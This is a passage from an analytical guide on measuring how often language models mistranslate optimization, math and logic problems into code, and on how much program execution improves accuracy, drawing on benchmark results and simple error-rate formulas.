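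This method works only for linear problems and requires someone to match the variables in the two programs. In one of Li, Huang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5 used a variable for every production level, while the expert program used a price for labour and a bound for each block of production. Both programs have the same optimal value, but their variables represent different things, so their feasible sets are not directly comparable.

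The reference also has to be trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues compared models' code with the models' own written formulations and could prove a match for 43.2% of outputs. Only 25.2% of outputs both matched and gave the benchmark's answer. For the other matches, 18% of all outputs, the code implemented the formulation exactly but the answer was marked wrong.

**A model judge** can read thousands of programs, but its raw count needs correcting. In Li and Hai's experiment, described earlier, the best judge flagged 93.2% of faulty programs and 11.7% of correct ones. If 20% of a set were mistranslated, that judge would flag 28% of it. To recover the true rate from the flagged share, subtract the false-alarm rate and divide by the difference between the two rates:

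(0.28 − 0.117) / (0.932 − 0.117) = 0.20.

This works only if the judge performs as well on the new problems as it did on the labelled ones, which contained planted errors. The hand-labelled sample from the third step can supply more relevant rates.

### How often an "optimal" answer is wrong

Li, Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models write efficient optimization programs, but they first had to check which programs were correct. They gave 561 tasks to 11 general-purpose models and five models trained specifically for optimization, and each model wrote one program per task. At least two specialists had reviewed each task and its reference programs.

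| Models | Programs | Reported an optimal solution | Wrong value | Wrong share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 general-purpose | 6,171 | 4,602 | 338 | 7.3% |
| 5 specialised | 2,805 | 458 | 166 | 36.2% |

The 36.2% applies only to the specialised models, all of them fairly small. Among the general-purpose models, the share ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (10 of 522) to 15.2% for Qwen 3 32B (56 of 369).

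Each percentage excludes the programs that never reported an optimal solution, which were 25% of the general-purpose models' programs and 84% of the specialised models'. A model that crashes on every hard task can therefore look reliable. Run rates can mislead in the opposite way. Claude Opus 4.6 reported more optimal solutions than GPT-5.5 (478 versus 470) but got fewer right (442 versus 447).

Two groups of tasks made up 9% of the benchmark but produced 32% of the general-purpose models' wrong values. One group has only five tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model overall, got none of them right, while the much weaker GLM-5.1 got three. A strong model doing worse than a weak one on a few tasks is a reason to check the tasks' wording and stored answers before blaming the translation.

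The 7.3% probably still underestimates mistranslation among these programs, because some that produced the right value must have done so by luck. Li, Huang and colleagues themselves say that a match shows only that the numbers agree on the data tested.

### The report of 91.1% feasible and 0.5% correct

Peran and colleagues report in their survey that DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 91.1% "solver feasibility" but only 0.5% "formulation correctness" when it wrote programs from a plain prompt. The figures come from Lian and colleagues' retail benchmark.

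Both terms suggest more than the researchers measured. "Solver feasibility" means the solver found a solution to the program the model wrote, but nobody checked that solution against the original problem. "Formulation correctness" means the best value was within 0.01% of the stored value, and nobody inspected the formulation. The 0.5% is one problem out of 190. At a tolerance of 1%, the figure rises to 3.7%, or seven problems.

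That result is also the study's most extreme. Under the same prompt, 72.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's outputs were feasible and 22.6% were correct. When DeepSeek had to set out its reasoning in four stages before giving the final code, 53.2% of its outputs were feasible and 3.7% were correct.

Some of the failures may come from unstated conventions. The prompts describe the business and supply the data, but deliberately leave out the equations and boundary conditions. The reference program, for example, charges a holding cost for stock carried into the next period but not for stock that expires. In the basic scenario, an unsold item of the standard product costs 2 to throw away and 1 per period to hold. In the item's last period, the reference program charges 2, while a program that also counts the holding cost charges 3. Lian and colleagues call this double-counting and say that models often do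 it, but a retailer might reasonably count both costs, since the item took up space until it expired.

All 38 problem types are variations on one scenario, so a single choice like this can put the answer outside the tolerance on many problems. Claude's 43 correct answers show that a model can often work out the intended conventions. The figures are good evidence that a feasible solution is a poor indicator of whether the program is right, but they don't show that DeepSeek misread 99.5% of the problems.

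### Feasibility on research problems and client projects

FrontierOR tested twelve models on larger problems. Each model wrote one program per task, with up to five attempts to fix crashes. The run rate below is for a very small instance of each task. The next two columns give shares of five large instances per task, each with a one-hour limit. The last column gives the most common category of error and its share of the errors found.

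| Model | Run rate | Valid solution | Within 1% of the reference | Largest error category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 60% | Implementation (32.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 44% | Constraints (39.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 42% | Implementation (34.6%) |
| Grok 4.20 | 94% | 21% | 18% | Constraints (35–46%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 87% | 17% | 13% | Constraints (35–46%) |
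| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 9% | 8% | Constraints (35–46%) |

Nearly all of Fable 5's programs ran, yet almost a third of its attempts on large instances produced no valid solution. Some of those attempts failed because the program ran out of time or searched badly, so this failure rate is not a mistranslation rate. To test how much translation mattered, the researchers gave five of the stronger models the correct mathematical formulation for 50 tasks. The average share of valid solutions fell slightly, from 48.7% to 46.4%, which suggests that misreading the problem was not the main obstacle. Fable 5 improved from 62% to 68%, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 42% to 31%.

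*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 31 tasks from paid consulting projects. Eleven models each attempted every task five times in a coding tool where they could run and revise their programs. They could also question a simulated client, but asked at least 87% of their questions before writing any solver code. A delivery counted as feasible only if it passed a hidden verifier on every test case.

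| Model | Feasible deliveries | Prominent errors (share of that model's errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | Objective and uncertainty (69.0% together) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | Implementation (33.3%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | Fixed constraints (42.7%) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 74.2% | Objective and uncertainty (70.5% together) |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | Implementation (33.1%) |

With only 31 tasks, the gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. When a delivery was feasible, its plan was on average about as good as the one human experts had given the client. Most of the shortfall therefore came from deliveries that broke a rule.

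GPT-5.6 Sol produced feasible solutions 84.5% of the time on this benchmark but only 34% on FrontierOR. The two benchmarks use different problems, and FrontierOR gave the model less help, letting it fix only crashes. Neither benchmark's failure rate is a good guide to how the model would do on van bills.

### What the error mix says about stronger models

Someone checking a model's programs can't tell from its general ability whether to look first for coding mistakes or misread problems. In FrontierOR, implementation errors are the largest category for the best model, and constraint errors are the largest for the second best. In OR-License, implementation errors are the largest category for only two of the eleven models, the second most reliable, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the least reliable, Hy3.

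FrontierOR separates badly formatted output from implementation errors, whereas OR-License puts implementation and delivery errors in one category. Wang, Liu and colleagues labelled errors by hand. In FrontierOR, AI agents labelled them after an expert had reviewed 50 cases and the researchers had corrected the agents' instructions.

A category's share of a model's errors doesn't show how often the model makes that kind of error. Suppose that in 100 programs, one model makes 10 errors, 4 of them in the constraints, and another makes 60, 21 of them in the constraints. Constraint errors are 40% of the first model's errors and 35% of the second's, but the second model makes over five times as many constraint errors. A model's share of implementation errors can also rise because it has stopped misreading constraints, even if it makes no more implementation errors than before. Wang, Liu and colleagues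 warn that their profiles show what needs correcting, not how much each kind of error contributes to a model's chance of failure. One attempt can also contain several errors.

Measuring an error rate requires counting all the programs checked, including those with no errors. If 8 of 100 randomly chosen programs omit a constraint, the omission rate is 8%, regardless of any other errors in the programs.

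## Estimating how much execution can add to accuracy

Running a program prevents calculation mistakes. How much this improves accuracy depends on how many of the model's wrong answers came from such mistakes, and on whether the model translates problems into code as well as it sets them up in prose.

### The formula and the break-even point

Leave lucky answers aside for now. A prose chain is right if the model sets the problem up correctly and then calculates correctly. Let *t* be the mistranslation rate in prose, and *c* the rate of miscalculation among chains with a correct set-up. Then

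accuracy in prose = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*).

A program is right if the model translates the problem correctly and the program runs. Let *t*′ be the mistranslation rate in code, and *r* the share of correctly translated programs that run. Then

accuracy in code = (1 − *t*′)*r*.

Since *r* can't be more than 1, accuracy in code can't exceed 1 − *t*′. If the model translates equally well in both formats and every correct program runs, execution adds (1 − *t*)*c* to accuracy.

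| *t* | *t*′ | *c* | *r* | Prose | Code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 100% | 72% | 80% | +8 |
| 20% | 28% | 10% | 100% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 100% | 79.2% | 80% | +0.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 95% | 79.2% | 76% | −3.2 |

The second row is the break-even point, where worse translation cancels the whole gain from execution. In general, the two methods are equally accurate when

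*t*′ = 1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)/*r*.

The last two rows apply to a model that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes in short calculations. Execution can add less than one percentage point to its accuracy, and switching to code lowers its accuracy if even 2% of its correct programs fail to run. When translation is equally good in both formats, execution helps only if *r* is greater than 1 − *c*.

### Clauses and calculations

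A translation has to get every clause of the problem right. If the model translates each clause correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-clause problem right with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. With 50 clauses the figure is 36%. To get ten-clause problems right 95% of the time, the model would need to translate each clause correctly 99.5% of the time.

The risk of miscalculation compounds in the same way, but with the number of calculations rather than clauses. Suppose the van firm has ten clauses in its terms and wants bills for 200 customers, all of which must be right. At five calculations a bill, a prose chain needs 1,000 calculations. If the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right only 37% of the time. When the risk of misreading the terms is included, all 200 bills are right 30% of the time with prose and 82% of the time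 with a program. For a single bill, execution would add less than half a percentage point.

### When the formula misleads

The formula leaves out mistranslations that give the right answer by luck. On true-or-false questions, about half of all mistranslations may score as correct, but luck plays a smaller part when the answer is a number. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the prose chain as a prompting method, examined 50 chains with correct answers from LaMDA, an early Google model, and found that only one or two were correct by luck (the paper gives both figures). In one, a third of 36 sunbathing penguins go swimming and a third go indoors, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The chain stopped after working out that 12 had gone indoors, which is also the number still sunbathing.

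The formula also assumes that a correctly translated program gives the right answer whenever it runs. This is reasonable for a sum or a reliable solver, but not for a search the model wrote itself, which may have a bug. In that case, *r* should count only the programs that return the right answer. A benchmark's run rate only roughly approximates *r*, because it includes mistranslated programs, which may crash more often.

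Errors in different clauses are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few hard problems, more problems come out entirely right, and 82% is too low. But 82% may be too high if clauses interact, as "100 miles a day" and "pooled over the hire" do, because the model can interpret each one correctly and still combine them wrongly.

The two mistranslation rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to calculation. A model writing prose generates each intermediate result, so a value like −100 extra miles may prompt it to recheck its setup. A model writing a program doesn't have that number unless the system runs the code and returns the output. But writing code requires the model to name each quantity and specify the operations on it, which may help it set the problem up.

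Two accuracy scores can't show how much execution contributed. They give the size of the gain, but many combinations of the unknowns *t*, *t*′, *c* and *r* would produce the same gain.

### PAL's scores

The results that made the method popular illustrate this. In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared prose chains with programs, both written by OpenAI's Codex, on GSM8K and GSM-HARD. They made GSM-HARD, a harder version of GSM8K, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The last column below assumes that Codex translated equally well in both formats and that every correct program ran.

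| Test | Prose | Code | Gain in points | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 | 9% |
| GSM-HARD | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 | 62% |
| GSM8K, majority of 40 answers | 78.0% | 80.4% | 2.4 | 3% |

The paper's running text gives slightly different scores for GSM-HARD, 20.1% and 61.5%, which would put *c* at 67%. Either figure is believable for a model doing long multiplication and division unaided. In one chain, Codex divided $4,906,296 by 180 and got $2,725,849, about 100 times the correct answer. Gao and colleagues also compared 25 pairs of prose chains, each with one chain for the original question and one for the version with a large number. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so Codex was mostly failing at the arithmetic.

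The last row shows an alternative to execution, which is to have the model answer each question 40 times and take the most common answer. This tends to remove occasional slips, because they produce many different wrong numbers while the right answer repeats. Lyu and colleagues found the same effect with their own prompts, where the gap on GSM8K shrank from 9.0 points to 2.0. Sampling takes 40 times as much computation as a single answer, so it isn't an attractive way to fix arithmetic alone. But it also raised the accuracy of the programs from 72.0% to 80.4%, presumably because some mistranslations vary from one attempt to the next.

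A two-point gap on GSM8K is hard to interpret because some of the test questions are faulty. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 GSM8K test questions and found 11 with wrong answers in the key and 9 that were ambiguous, about 2% in total. These faults affect both methods, but not necessarily equally.

### The calculator test

The 9% figure for GSM8K assumes equal translation. Wei and colleagues ran a test that avoids this assumption. They left the model's prose chains unchanged, except that they recalculated the equations in Python and carried the corrected results into later steps. Because the set-up stays the same, any improvement comes from correcting the arithmetic.

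| Model | Prose chain | With calculator | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3% | 17.8% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 46.9% | 49.6% | 5% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9% | 58.6% | 3% |
| Codex | 63.1% | 65.4% | 4% |

For Codex, the calculator added 2.3 points, while switching to programs added 6.4. The difference is larger for GPT-3. Gao and colleagues tested the same version, text-davinci-002, and its accuracy rose from 46.9% with prose to 65.8% with code. The calculator accounts for only 2.7 points of that 18.9-point gain.

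Most of the remaining 16 points probably came from better translation, which would make *t*′ lower than *t*. Some may have come from correcting arithmetic errors that the calculator missed, since it could correct only equations that the chain spelled out, and it carried results forward by matching text. This was not always reliable, and on the ASDiv word problems the calculator lowered PaLM's accuracy from 73.9% to 72.6%.

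Writing code instead of prose can also make translation worse. An older version of GPT-3, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems with prose and only 8.6% with code. It wrote code poorly, and an interpreter can't correct errors in how a program represents the problem.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers to see what would have fixed them. A calculator alone would have fixed 8%. Another 34% contained calculation errors along with other mistakes, so correcting the arithmetic would not have fixed them. Apart from any calculation errors, 16% had the right reasoning but put the wrong numbers into the equations, 22% were missing one step, and 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

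Counting miscalculations therefore overstates how much execution can fix. Arithmetic was wrong in 42% of these chains, but it was the only problem in 8%. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, a smaller version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The correct answer is 8, but a calculator would not have corrected the mistake because the multiplication was right.

### Removing the solver

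Lyu and colleagues had Codex write its usual program and then state the answer itself, without executing the code. The table compares this with their full method and with an ordinary chain of thought written in prose.

| Task | Program, run by a machine | Program, answered by the model | Prose chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.3% | 21.5% | 63.3% |
| Dates | 81.6% | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| Family relationships | 58.9% | 39.5% | 48.5% |
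| Household robot plans | 89.3% | 92.2% | 86.4% |

Lyu and colleagues' method scored 72.3% on GSM8K, compared with 63.3% for reasoning in prose. The realistic gain from their method is this 9.0-point difference, because someone who had no interpreter would ask for prose. Removing the solver lowered accuracy by 50.8 points, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the solver is essential. That is true of their method, but the drop is a poor estimate of what execution adds, because the model did far worse without the solver than it did in prose. A prose chain records each intermediate result, so each step is small. A program such as `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` records only the formula, so without a solver the model has to get from a list of formulas to the final number in one step.

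The same reasoning applies to the 23.2% that Codex scored when Gao and colleagues had it work out the results of its own code. This score shows that programs need an interpreter, but the calculator test suggests that much of their advantage over prose had another source. Gao and colleagues took the score as evidence that the main benefit of their method comes from the interpreter.

The robot plans were the exception, because each action in the plan corresponds to a line of the program and little is left for the solver to compute. Codex did slightly better on these plans without the solver.

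### Faults in GSM-HARD

GSM-HARD shows by far the largest gain from execution, so it matters whether its answers are right. Gao and colleagues produced most of the new answers to its 1,319 altered questions with their own method. If one of Codex's programs had answered the original question correctly, they put the new number into that program and used its output as the official answer. For the other 29%, they sampled more programs to find one that got the original right, and they answered the last 50 questions by hand.

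This is sound only if a program that gets the original answer right is a faithful translation. The researchers read 25 of the programs and found them all correct, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as 13%. A program that got the original answer right by luck would have put a wrong answer in the key, and a model that later wrote the same program would have been marked correct.

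The new numbers also make some questions absurd. In one, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the question asks how many are yellow. Python will return a negative number without raising an error. *MARIO* (2024), which describes a system that combines code with reasoning in words, reports negative ages and fractional people in the data, as well as solutions that had not changed when the numbers did. It advises against using the dataset until these errors are corrected. The criticism is fair, although the system had scored poorly on GSM-HARD, partly because it tended to refuse or round off senseless results.

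Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) show the size of the problem more clearly in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, where they conclude that GSM-HARD is "not really hard". Their model scored 70.3% on GSM8K and 54.8% on GSM-HARD. Accepting its raw results, without rounding or removing minus signs, raised the GSM-HARD score to 63.3%. They then read the first 50 questions that the model still got wrong and found that the answer key was wrong in 25. If that proportion holds for the rest, about 18% of the answers in GSM-HARD are wrong.

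These faults don't overturn the comparison between prose and code. A wrong answer in the key usually counts against both methods, and if such errors lower both scores in the same proportion, the implied *c* doesn't change. Keys that consist of raw program output do favour programs, so 62% is probably somewhat too high. But unaided arithmetic was clearly Codex's main difficulty with these questions.

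### Large numbers and translation

Codex's score with programs fell from 72.0% on GSM8K to 61.2% on GSM-HARD, although the interpreter handles large numbers as easily as small ones. The faulty answer key could explain the whole drop, but the larger numbers may also have made the questions harder to translate.

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with prose chains. They took 100 GSM8K questions and varied their numbers at six scales, from the original number of digits up to the millions. When a chain gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o turned its reasoning into Python. If the program gave the right answer, they classed the error as one of arithmetic or of copying a number, and otherwise as one of logic. They checked 200 cases by hand and found 197 classed correctly. They gave GPT-4o a list of the question's numbers but not the question,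 because it tended to repair faulty logic when it could see the whole text.

Logical errors became more common as the numbers grew, even though the logic of the questions stayed the same. From the smallest to the largest scale, the rate rose by 14 points for Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, and by about 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. So *t* depends on the size of the numbers for a weak model, though it seems safe to treat it as constant for a stronger one.

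Miscopied numbers, such as 1,337,042 written as 13,337,042, also limit how much an interpreter can improve accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues found such errors in 4 of 100 responses by Qwen 2.5 7B at the largest scale. Their method groups these with arithmetic errors, but running a program would not fix them, because it would compute with the wrong number.

The wording of a prompt can also affect accuracy, whether or not it asks for code. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined a claim that models do worse on GSM8K questions when the names and numbers change. Only 8 of 20 open models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. For five of these, the change was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompts, two asking for prose and two for code. An improvement attributed to code may therefore be one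 that a better-worded prose prompt would also have produced.

### Reasoning models on planning problems

The early results come from models that wrote only a few lines of working. Reasoning models check and revise their work at length, which should reduce *c* and leave less for execution to add.

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 problems from each of four sets: scheduling a meeting, planning a trip between cities, planning a day of meetings and solving logic-grid puzzles. Each model answered the problems directly and also wrote programs to solve them, both in plain Python and for the solver Z3. A model could revise a program up to five times if the program crashed or found no plan, but it could not revise its direct answers.

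Programs did worse than direct answers in 12 of 16 pairings of a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini or GPT-5) with a problem set. For two models without long reasoning, programs did worse in 4 of 8 pairings. These counts add up to 16 of 24, but the abstract gives 15. Each set had 100 problems, so a gap of less than about ten points in any one pairing could be chance. The counts are therefore better evidence that programs had no general advantage than that they are worse.

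The error analysis suggests that translation is the main problem. Revision removed most crashes and most cases with no plan, but not the wrong plans. The researchers read a sample of programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 and found that most faults were misstated constraints, which made up 95% of Qwen3's faults. One program treated a meeting's start time as its end time. Missing constraints were much less common, although the paper's introduction and conclusion mention them as a main cause. Omissions were the largest group in the audit by Wang, Song and colleagues, so the mix of errors seems to depend on the type of problem.

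Amonkar and colleagues also tested whether programs hold up better as problems grow. In 10 of 12 pairings, accuracy with Python was less than half as high on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. There is a good argument that programs should do better on larger problems, since the number of possible plans can grow exponentially with problem size while the text needed to describe the problem grows only in proportion. But the chance of getting the whole description right shrinks with every clause, which makes the drop less surprising. If each clause has a 98% chance of being right, 35 extra clauses roughly halve the chance that the whole description is right.

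The results can be read more favourably, because the study tested a basic version of the method. Its prompts showed the output format but no example program. In the later experiments described above, replacing a problem's values with placeholders made one model's day-planning programs considerably more accurate. Programs also usually needed fewer reasoning tokens than direct answers, so they might be worth using even if they were slightly less accurate.

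### Where solvers still win

*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies what kind of logic a problem needs, then has the model translate the problem for a suitable solver. On a mixture of five sets of problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.1% without solvers to 92.1% with them. On ProofWriter's deduction problems, it rose from 60.3% to 94.7%.

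These results fit the formula too. GPT-4o is an older model that doesn't reason at length, so it makes many mistakes over a long chain of deductions, and each rule in ProofWriter is easy to translate. On FOLIO, where the sentences are harder to translate into logic, accuracy was lower with the solver (69.1%) than without it (76.0%).

In the same paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 73.4% with solvers and 67.2% with the best prompt without them, but this comparison is less convincing. With a plain prompt, the model scored 2.2% on a set of true-or-false questions, where guessing would give about 50%, probably because the scoring didn't recognise the form of its answers.

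Small models did much worse with solvers than without them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.0% with a solver and 48.7% with a plain prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute 60–80% of the small models' errors to invalid formal text. Training on GPT-4o's translations raised Llama's solver score to 41.0%. The same training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model built for programming, from 26.2% to 59.6%, slightly above its best result without a solver.

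### Contract clauses

The legal study *Know Your Limits*, from June 2026, used a task with little calculation and difficult language. In each of 610 examples, the model was given a clause from a confidentiality agreement and a statement, and had to decide whether the clause guarantees the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the first column below, the model gave a verdict directly. In the next two, it first translated both texts into logic, then either judged the formal version itself or used the solver Z3 to do so. The last column shows the solver's score divided by the share of valid programs.

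| Model | Plain verdict | Model judges formal version | Solver | Invalid programs | Solver, valid programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% | 59.0% |

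The solver was less accurate than the model's own reading of the formal version for all five models, and more accurate than the plain verdict only for Claude. Invalid programs explain more than half of the solver's shortfall against the plain verdict for DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen, and all of it for Llama. But for the first three, the solver is still less accurate than the plain verdict when only valid programs count, which suggests that mistranslation explains much of the remaining gap.

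The paper interprets the results as a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, in which models score higher because they rely on assumptions that the formal text doesn't contain. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers had relabelled the examples by strict logic, under which an unstated assumption should lead to a wrong answer. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Under the new labels, this doesn't guarantee use only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state that purpose. When a model's verdict matches such a label and the solver's doesn't, it is more likely that the formal version was wrong and the model answered correctly despite the error.

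Claude's accuracy with the solver may also be higher than reported. In the paper's breakdown, Claude's wrong verdicts with the solver add up to 12.0% of the examples, but its reported error rate is 25.5%. For DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen, wrong verdicts and invalid programs together come close to the reported total. If Claude's missing 13.5% were programs that gave no verdict, its accuracy with the solver would be about 86% on the remaining examples, compared with 83.0% when it reads the examples itself.

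The overall scores don't show that the solver reduces one kind of error. Claude wrongly said that a clause guaranteed a statement, when the clause left the matter open, in 20.3% of examples with a plain verdict and 3.9% with the solver. Every other model also made this mistake less often with the solver. A lawyer who would rely on a supposed guarantee might accept a lower overall score in exchange for fewer of these errors.

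### Which problems favour execution

Execution adds most when a short description leads to a lot of calculation. Gao and colleagues gave Codex lists of objects and asked questions such as how many were vegetables. Its accuracy was 73.0% when it reasoned in prose and 96.7% when it wrote programs, because keeping count of the items is harder than classifying them. Calculating a year of daily interest or checking thousands of possible orders for a schedule also takes many steps from a short description. So does running a program again on a firm's new data, since the model has to translate the terms only once.

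The model must also be able to write the program's language well. On general-knowledge questions, Lyu and colleagues' method used Datalog, a logic language that was probably rare in Codex's training data, and it scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for reasoning in prose. Among the questions that only prose reasoning got right, 29% of the method's errors were syntax errors. The general-knowledge questions also depended more on knowing facts than on combining them, so a solver could add little.

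Execution adds the least accuracy when a problem has many clauses, each clause needs little calculation, and the model reasons at length before it answers. Trip planning nearly fit this description in the 2025 comparison, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were consistently more accurate there when they answered directly than when they wrote programs. But the same two models did better with programs when planning a day of meetings, so the type of problem alone isn't a reliable guide to whether execution will help.

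Someone can estimate the gain on a particular task by repeating the calculator test, taking 100 prose chains, recalculating every equation and counting how many wrong answers become right. If 3 do, correct arithmetic adds about 3 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 8. The same model can then write programs for the same 100 problems. If the programs score 10 points higher than the original chains, better translation probably accounts for much of the difference. If they score lower, worse translation or programs that fail to run have lost more points than correct arithmetic gained.
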